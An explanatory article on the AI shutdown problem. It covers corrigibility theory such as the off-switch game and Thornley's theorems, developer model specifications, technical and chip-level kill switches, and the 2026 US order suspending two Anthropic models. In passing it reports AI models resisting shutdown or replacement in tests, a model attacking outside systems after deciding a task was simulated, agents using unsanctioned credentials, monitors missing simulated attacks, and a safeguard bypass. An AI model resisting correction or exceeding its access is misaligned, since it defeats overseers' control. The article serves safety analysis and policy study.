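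The argument for self-preservation assumes that the system chooses among plans by their results, that it knows some plan affects whether it keeps running, and that nothing else it values counts against that plan. A chatbot that answers one question and stops meets few of these conditions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) therefore claims only that a capable system may have reason to protect itself, not that every AI system will.

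Some researchers have tried to show that most goals favour staying on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, gives a proof that holds under fairly broad conditions. The basic idea is to count the lasting states an agent can end up in. If there are ten, one of which is "off", and the agent's reward for each is random, "off" is best under only about a tenth of the possible reward functions.

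The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered randomly chosen desires but reached a weaker conclusion, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. Gallow found that an agent with such desires would be biased towards choices that preserve its desires and leave it more options later, but that the odds of it promoting its own survival were no better than even. The result depends partly on what counts as an outcome, because the world can go on in many different ways after a machine stops, and random desires might rank some of those futures very highly.

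Real models don't get their goals at random, so in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the argument. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Training then doesn't determine how much the agent values states it has never visited. For each function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another that swaps the value of "off" with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the second function favours staying on. When there are many such states, most of the functions favour staying on.

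Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because language models, like people, carry lessons over to new cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but the transfer isn't always reliable, as Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas showed.

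Thorstad also points out that a system can have several goals. A robot that values both coffee and its owner's wishes may gain more by letting its owner switch it off. The argument that a system would resist shutdown is weakest when resisting would cause a catastrophe, because a system that cares at all about people would usually count that as a terrible result, even if it survived. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the usual case for existential risk.

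Some models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this in most of them.

### Making a machine indifferent

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues gave the name *corrigible* to a system that lets its programmers correct it or turn it off. They required four things of it:

- It tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off.
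- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

They then looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how highly the system ranks it. One candidate was utility indifference, which co-author Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2010. Suppose a robot expects 100 points if it finishes its work and 0 if someone shuts it down. If the designers add 100 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, the robot expects 100 points either way and gains nothing by preventing the press.

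But the robot gains nothing by protecting the button either. If the button is wearing out and repairing it would lose the robot a hundredth of a point, the robot will let it break, which fails the third requirement. Any small benefit from being off would also give the robot a reason to press the button itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and colleagues set five formal requirements for the utility function, proved that their designs did not meet all of them, and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

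The compensation also has to be exactly the right amount. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined a naive version that gives the system whatever it expects to score once someone can press the button. Suppose our robot expects 100 points if nobody comes near the button, but only 60 once somebody is standing beside it. The compensation is then 60, so the robot still does better by keeping people away. Giving it the amount it would have expected had it avoided shutdown removes this particular incentive.

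Another problem is that a system indifferent to being switched off has no reason to prepare for a shutdown order. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can work if, among other conditions, the human stays vigilant and can still shut down any agents the system has created. Without the second of these conditions, the system may create helper agents that don't obey. This is now a practical problem because coding agents routinely launch helper agents.

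*Absolutist AI* (2023) calls balancing the indifference nearly impossible and proposes absolute duties instead. The system would prefer that nobody press the button, but it would have a duty not to interfere and another to comply. This removes the need for balancing, but the duties are a specification like any other, and the system still has a motive to find gaps in them.

### The off-switch game

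A machine may have a reason to keep its off switch if it treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what is best for that human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing human oversight, such as disabling the switch.

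Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, a good action goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities. The first is the average benefit to the human when the action is good, multiplied by the probability that it is good. The second is the average harm when the action is bad, multiplied by the probability that it is bad. In the example these are 6 and 8, so the advantage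 is 6.

The robot can gain by waiting for the human's decision only if that decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning hit the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from the interruption, and it would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Now let the robot be 95% sure that the action is good, and let the human be wrong 10% of the time. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Deferring is worth

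0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45.

The human now blocks enough good actions to outweigh the bad ones they stop, and the robot does slightly better by bypassing them.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate | Value of a bad action | Acting | Switching off | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 95% | 0% | −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.45 |
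| 95% | 10% | −200 | −0.5 | 0 | 7.55 |

When the robot is 60% confident, deferring is its best choice unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time. That limit falls to about 9.5% at 95% confidence and about 2% at 99%. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of what people want, unless its overseers also become more accurate. Higher stakes can restore that reason, as the last row shows.

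Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a machine that is mistakenly confident does the same calculation as one whose confidence is justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) cautions designers that when humans are imperfectly rational, a system that learns their preferences but doesn't account for its own uncertainty risks disabling its off switch.

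Carey replies that the robot in the game learns from the human's order only if its programmers gave it a sensible range of possible objectives. If they accidentally left out the true one, the robot may not treat the order as evidence against its plan, and may carry on. People most need to be able to shut a system down when its programmers have made such a mistake, so Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, carefully checked component works.

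In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. The proof relies on the standard result that free information never makes a decision worse on average, which assumes that the machine maximises expected utility. A machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can sometimes prefer to decide without the information. The second reason is that even a machine that values learning may doubt that it will learn people's actual preferences from what they do, as in the example with the 10% error rate.

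### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley described the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems suggesting that preferences that seem ordinary make such an agent hard to design.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected values of these choices are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If the values of carrying on and shutting down were swapped, it would try to get someone to press the button. The theorem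 extends this to any agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about tampering with the button only because of its consequences.

An agent that was exactly indifferent between carrying on and shutting down would avoid the problem, but if it can rank every pair of outcomes, one extra point on either side creates a preference. Thornley's other theorems suggest that such preferences will be common and that agents may make sacrifices to act on them, with more patient agents making larger sacrifices.

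Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on the pavement but drop it when told to, so its preferences depend on whether anyone has given an order. A request to shut down also carries information, because people who urgently want a machine to stop may know of some danger. An agent that cares about human wishes would therefore have two reasons to comply that Thornley's basic setting leaves out.

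Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train it separately only if the agent lacked general respect for human wishes. The 2026 incidents offer Thorstad some support, since a firm note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every rerun of its attack. But the note concerned a task, not a shutdown, and a note in a rerun is easier to obey than an order the model has already found a reason to discount.

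### No preference between a short life and a long one

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five coins to four if both runs last ten minutes. It has no preference between five coins in ten minutes and fifty in an hour. Adding a coin to either option still doesn't give it a preference, as it would if the two were tied. The agent therefore has no reason to give up coins to make its run longer or shorter.

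Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a certain square prolonged the run. They wanted the agents to choose at random between the possible lengths, and measured this with

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability of a run of length *l*. With two possible lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They also measured usefulness, by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

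Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a large loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent prolongs the run and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

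How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If people do, its neutrality is only a small drawback. But a robot that has to recharge its own battery would do its job poorly if it recharged only half the time it needed to.

Thornley's approach also shows that an agent can accept shutdown without being uncertain about human wishes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two ideas in a version of the off-switch game where the human sends a shutdown instruction along with their preferences about tasks. One requirement is that the robot's ranking of tasks and its attitude to shutdown should not depend on each other.

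### Systems that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson took the opposite approach, proposing AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would get useful work from such a system by making shutdown the reward. The system would have little reason to keep running for long or to gather large amounts of resources. It might also act as a tripwire, since a system that became able to break out of its controls would first use that ability to switch itself off, alerting its developers.

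Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, which is that a system that wants people to shut it down may manipulate or frighten them into doing so. Suppose finishing a difficult task brings shutdown 80% of the time and threatening to damage a power station brings it 99% of the time. A system that wanted only to be shut down would choose the threat. Goldstein and Robinson think developers can overcome this, but the system would behave well only while useful work remained its surest route to shutdown. Thornley's requirements rule out such a system, while Thorstad's allow an agent to encourage its own shutdown, because this would be desirable if the agent were about to cause a catastrophe.

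### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI don't give their models a utility function, but both now describe in writing how a model should respond to correction. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements during the present period of AI development. Claude may object openly and, like a conscientious objector, refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent. But if someone with the proper authority wants to stop an action or pause the model, Claude should not resist by lying, sabotage or escape.

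Askell and Carlsmith's main argument compares models with good or bad values that either accept or resist correction. If a model has good values, little is lost when it accepts correction, because people will seldom stop it when stopping is disastrous. If its values are bad, accepting correction may prevent a catastrophe. A model that resists correction is safe only if its values happen to be good, and developers cannot yet check this reliably. Askell and Carlsmith accept that they may end up restricting a model that deserved more trust.

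They also want Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, whether or not it accepts the argument, and to keep to it even when it is confident in its own reasoning. This goes further than the off-switch game, in which a machine stops deferring once it is confident enough. But they do not want complete obedience, because a fully obedient model would be only as good as the people controlling it.

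OpenAI added similar guidance in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the update as a response to smarter models taking more consequential actions. The previous version already told models not to try to avoid being shut down. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, the new version makes cooperation with oversight a separate principle that no developer or user can override. Models must let authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and must not undermine human control of future models. The new version says a model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. A model that disagrees with a decision should say so through legitimate channels where these exist.

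Another new rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. This addresses the reasoning that led Claude Mythos 5 to continue its attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the section on correction but finds it odd that this rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects may be just as real. OpenAI also acknowledges in the specification that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

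Both companies limit whose orders of this kind their models should accept. OpenAI refers to legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing the model. For Claude, Anthropic makes the final decisions on safety through its official processes, which can include complying with government regulation. Users and operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) can also stop or correct it within the limits of their roles. If thieves take the weights, or a group inside Anthropic bypasses the official processes, Claude no longer has a duty to support their efforts to control it.

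This exception prevents a thief from relying on Claude's obedience, but it requires Claude to judge who is legitimate. Askell and Carlsmith note that Claude often has little context, cannot always check what people tell it, and may face people who deliberately try to deceive it. Claude could therefore obey an impostor, or mistake a genuine order to stop for an impostor's.

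## What a shutdown can reach in practice

A model runs only while computers process its weights, so people can stop it without its cooperation. But a popular model runs as many copies at once, often in several data centres, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. People can stop a model at several points, and a shutdown with a wider reach usually stops more unrelated work too.

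### From one task to the power supply

The speeds below are rough estimates, counted from the moment someone decides to stop the model.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | Speed | What else stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The user, the customer's staff or an automatic monitor | Seconds | Nothing | Programs the agent started elsewhere keep running |
| One account | The developer | Seconds to minutes | All the customer's work with the model | The user may open another account |
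| The public service | The developer | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model | Copies inside the company keep running |
| All copies on the developer's machines | The developer | Minutes to hours | Research and monitoring that use the model | Partners or thieves may have copies |
| The cloud provider's machines | The cloud company | Minutes, once it agrees to act | Possibly the developer's other models | The developer may use several providers |
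| The chips (proposed) | Whoever issues their licences | When the current licence runs out | Everything else on those chips | Chips built without the mechanism, or altered to bypass it, keep working |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Seconds, if backup power goes off too | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings keep running |

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that under the company's new procedure, when an alert indicates that an agent may be dangerous, staff must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they don't have to prove the danger first. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

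An automatic shutdown depends on a monitor that detects the danger. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent uses. Presumably it can block only the credentials the operator knows about, and Claude models have sometimes used others in sandbox tests. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from the companies that had installed it.

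A shutdown may also cut off more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

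Cloud companies can help shut down a model when its developer is slow to act or has lost control of its own systems. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests that developers agree on tools and procedures with these companies in advance, since the companies may have unique leverage over a shutdown.

### Slowing, suspending, withdrawing and deleting

A developer can restrict a model by capping the number of prompts, users or applications, or by removing features such as web browsing. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover that people are using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after finding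 the culprits.

Suspending a model turns off access but leaves the weights in place, so the company can restore the service quickly. Withdrawing it takes the model off the market, either permanently or until an independent review approves its return. The company may need to withdraw older versions too if they could have the same fault. Deleting it destroys every copy of the weights, including backups. After that, the company could only try to train a similar model from scratch.

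A company has good reasons to keep a faulty model. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5, the company could not have rerun it to find out why it attacked outside systems. Researchers also need old models to reproduce earlier results, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies a conflict between this need and shutting models down.

The prospect of deletion may give a model a motive to misbehave. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes in *On model weight preservation*, the company promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It made this promise partly because keeping every old model available to the public would cost too much. Anthropic's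 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments.

The drawback is that someone may steal preserved weights. Deletion removes that risk, but only if no copy has already left the company.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it offline, copy it and retrain it. The developer can't switch it off remotely, and removing the download page affects only people who don't yet have a copy. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. O'Brien and colleagues treat their theft as irreversible and suggest automatic responses for cases where people would react too slowly.

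A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI gives its staff to assess an alert. The thief would need about 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips to hold it in memory, and a small company could rent that many. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, so cloud companies and chip controls can limit how widely someone uses a stolen model even if they can't prevent all use.

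A leak may also force a developer to withdraw a different model. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, users of a leaked model develop attacks on a stronger model's filters faster than its developer can block them. The developer has to take the stronger model offline, although nobody has stolen its weights.

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the frontier, which limits what a shutdown can achieve. Suppose the lag is six months and a developer withdraws a model two months after release because it is too good at finding software flaws. An open-weight model with similar skill would appear about four months later. Defenders could use those four months to fix the flaws, but the skill would still become widely available. Withdrawal works better against a fault specific to one model, such as a tendency to ignore its sandbox, because other developers' models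 may not share it.

Competitors' hosted models also stay available after a shutdown. Critics of the June order argued that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was filling the gap left by Fable 5 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

### Chips that need a licence

A control built into chips could stop copies of a model even if no developer can find them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed one in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each AI chip for data centres would contain a security module, a protected component that checks whether the chip has approved software and a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would hold the keys for issuing licences and renew the licences periodically. If a licence lapsed, the module would block the chip.

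How quickly a regulator can stop chips by refusing to renew their licences depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose licences last 30 days and chips renew theirs on different dates. After the regulator stops renewing them, the chips run for another 15 days on average, and some for nearly 30. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but if the licensing service broke down for more than a day, every chip that relied on it would stop. Licences are therefore better suited to disabling smuggled chips than to stopping a model in an emergency. A lapsed licence would also stop any other work on the chip, because the licence controls the chip and not the model.

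Whoever controls the keys has power over other people's computers. An attacker who stole them could license smuggled chips, and one who blocked renewals could shut down legitimate data centres. A government could refuse renewals to foreign companies during a trade dispute. Designers could reduce these risks by dividing the keys among several parties. If any three of five parties can renew a licence, a thief or government with only one share cannot issue licences, but any three parties can stop the chips by refusing to renew. If all five have to agree, any one of them can stop the chips.

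Much of the technology already exists. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and the H100 appears from public documents to have the features needed for a basic licensing system. Companies might be able to add one to existing chips through a software update within about a year. But commercial security features generally can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. A more recent design would put thousands of security circuits on every chip. Each circuit would check the licence separately, so an attacker could not succeed by disabling just one.

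The US Congress has been considering a weaker measure. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to verify the location of exported AI chips. Foster explains in the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that the act includes only a study of further mechanisms.

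The strictest version of location checking sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can expose smuggling but can't shut a chip down. The bill would also accept less demanding methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who expected an inspection could move smuggled chips beforehand.

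The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately but never in writing that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features could give attackers new ways into the chips. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to put the measure in the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected a final text in December. Even if it passes, the United States will be able to find some smuggled chips but not turn them off.

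### The cost of stopping

If a bank uses a model to check payments for fraud and the model stops, the bank has to hold the payments or let them through unchecked. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases, patients could die when it suddenly stops. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and such customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. An older model helps only if it doesn't share the fault, and staff need enough practice to take over.

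O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to first warn customers who use the model for safety-critical work and tell them what can replace it. Developers should also alert the relevant government agencies and other developers whose models may have the same weakness. An email and a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers. Contracts need exceptions for emergencies, because a company that has guaranteed nearly constant service may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

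Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. one day in June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing access. Its other models kept running, so customers could switch to those. Business Tech Navigator, a trade site, reported that programs with the withdrawn model's name written into their code failed. About 100 security professionals protested in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

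Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models to the systemic risks of the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). If three companies each serve a third of the market and one stops, the other two each need 50% more capacity to take on its customers. They may not have enough spare chips, so a customer's fallback could fail when many others need it too.

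O'Brien and colleagues compare model shutdowns with trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. Both can start automatically at a threshold set in advance, so nobody has to argue about whether to stop during the crisis. Unlike a stock exchange, which knows when trading will resume after a halt, a developer may not know how long it will take to repair a model.

Anthropic described the June order as a product recall. Stopping a hosted model is easier than recalling a car, because the developer doesn't have to reach each customer. Recalling an open-weight model is harder, because every owner can make more copies.

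Clinical trials can take longer to restart than to stop. AstraZeneca paused its trials of a Covid-19 vaccine after a participant fell ill, and needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of them. A developer that expects a similar delay may hesitate to suspend a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

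## Legal powers to stop an AI model

A developer can withdraw its own model at any time, but a government needs a law that lets it order the withdrawal. Most AI laws only require companies to write safety plans and report accidents. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge away from foreign rivals, to stop two models.

### The order of 12 June

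Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy stressed that the concern extended to the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

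The next day the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic. The company then needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. In the letter, he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them inside the United States as well as abroad. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian in Chicago on a work visa was also covered. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

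Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body.

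The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use it, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because Anthropic knew who its users were. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

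### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side the day after the order, in an account summarised by Tom's Hardware. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5's users from the full hacking skills of Mythos 5, and that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused.

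According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if regulators withdrew models for this kind of bypass, no company could release a new one.

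Tests published at the end of June support Anthropic's position on the technique. Eight other models could write the same exploit, and Anthropic found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws. The tests were Anthropic's own, and it had the most to lose, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, independently reached a similar view. She saw Amazon's findings and described prompts designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

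However, the tests cover what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, not what a more determined attacker might have got by building on their technique. Sacks's claim that the government asked Anthropic to act first also has some support, since Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The government may have had another motive. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with it.

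Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI policy, argues that the two sides may have been applying different tests. One test is whether a model lets an adversary do something they could not already do with other tools. Under this test, Anthropic's results are close to decisive. The other test is whether the model has a dangerous capability at all, even if eight other models have it too. The first test keeps controls rare, but officials may get proof that a capability is new only after it has spread and can't be taken back. The second is easier to apply because officials need to examine only one model. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so this test could justify stopping almost any of them.

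CAISI already tests frontier models before release, but Hoefer notes that there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. A developer therefore couldn't have known in advance that it would lose two models because of a finding like Amazon's.

### Is access to a model an export?

Three days after the order, before the letter became public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out the order's likely legal basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He explains that the Export Administration Regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS normally has to make rules through a slow public process, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately.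 It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible but points out that the case depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. There are three candidates.

The model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. It might also lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

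The regulations define technology partly as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answer might qualify if it gave working instructions for a cyberattack, but an ordinary answer, such as a recipe, would not. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

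The order restricted access to the running model, which is what export control law fits least well. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend them to such use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The published letter added new problems. It relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Commerce used a rule about a short list of countries to restrict every foreign national, and notes that Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence use it was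 concerned about. The letter is also hard to defend as a control on particular answers because it names the models themselves.

The essay also gives reasons to doubt that a conversation "releases" a model's technology, as the deemed-export rule requires. A user sees an answer but never the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule doesn't follow that reasoning for ordinary software. It covers only a program's human-readable source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct that code from the version a computer runs.

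The law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for turning that concern into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

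A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later the government withdrew the controls, which may leave the court nothing to decide. Challengers are also limited to arguing that the government exceeded its powers or violated the constitution, because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies.

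Commerce did not need approval from any other part of the government to issue the order. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review companies' applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

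### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress on 23 July that would give the government an explicit power to stop an AI model. Lieu cited the June order as evidence that the bill was needed. In August, he wrote in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) that Washington had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

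The sponsors also cited the attack on Hugging Face. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source.

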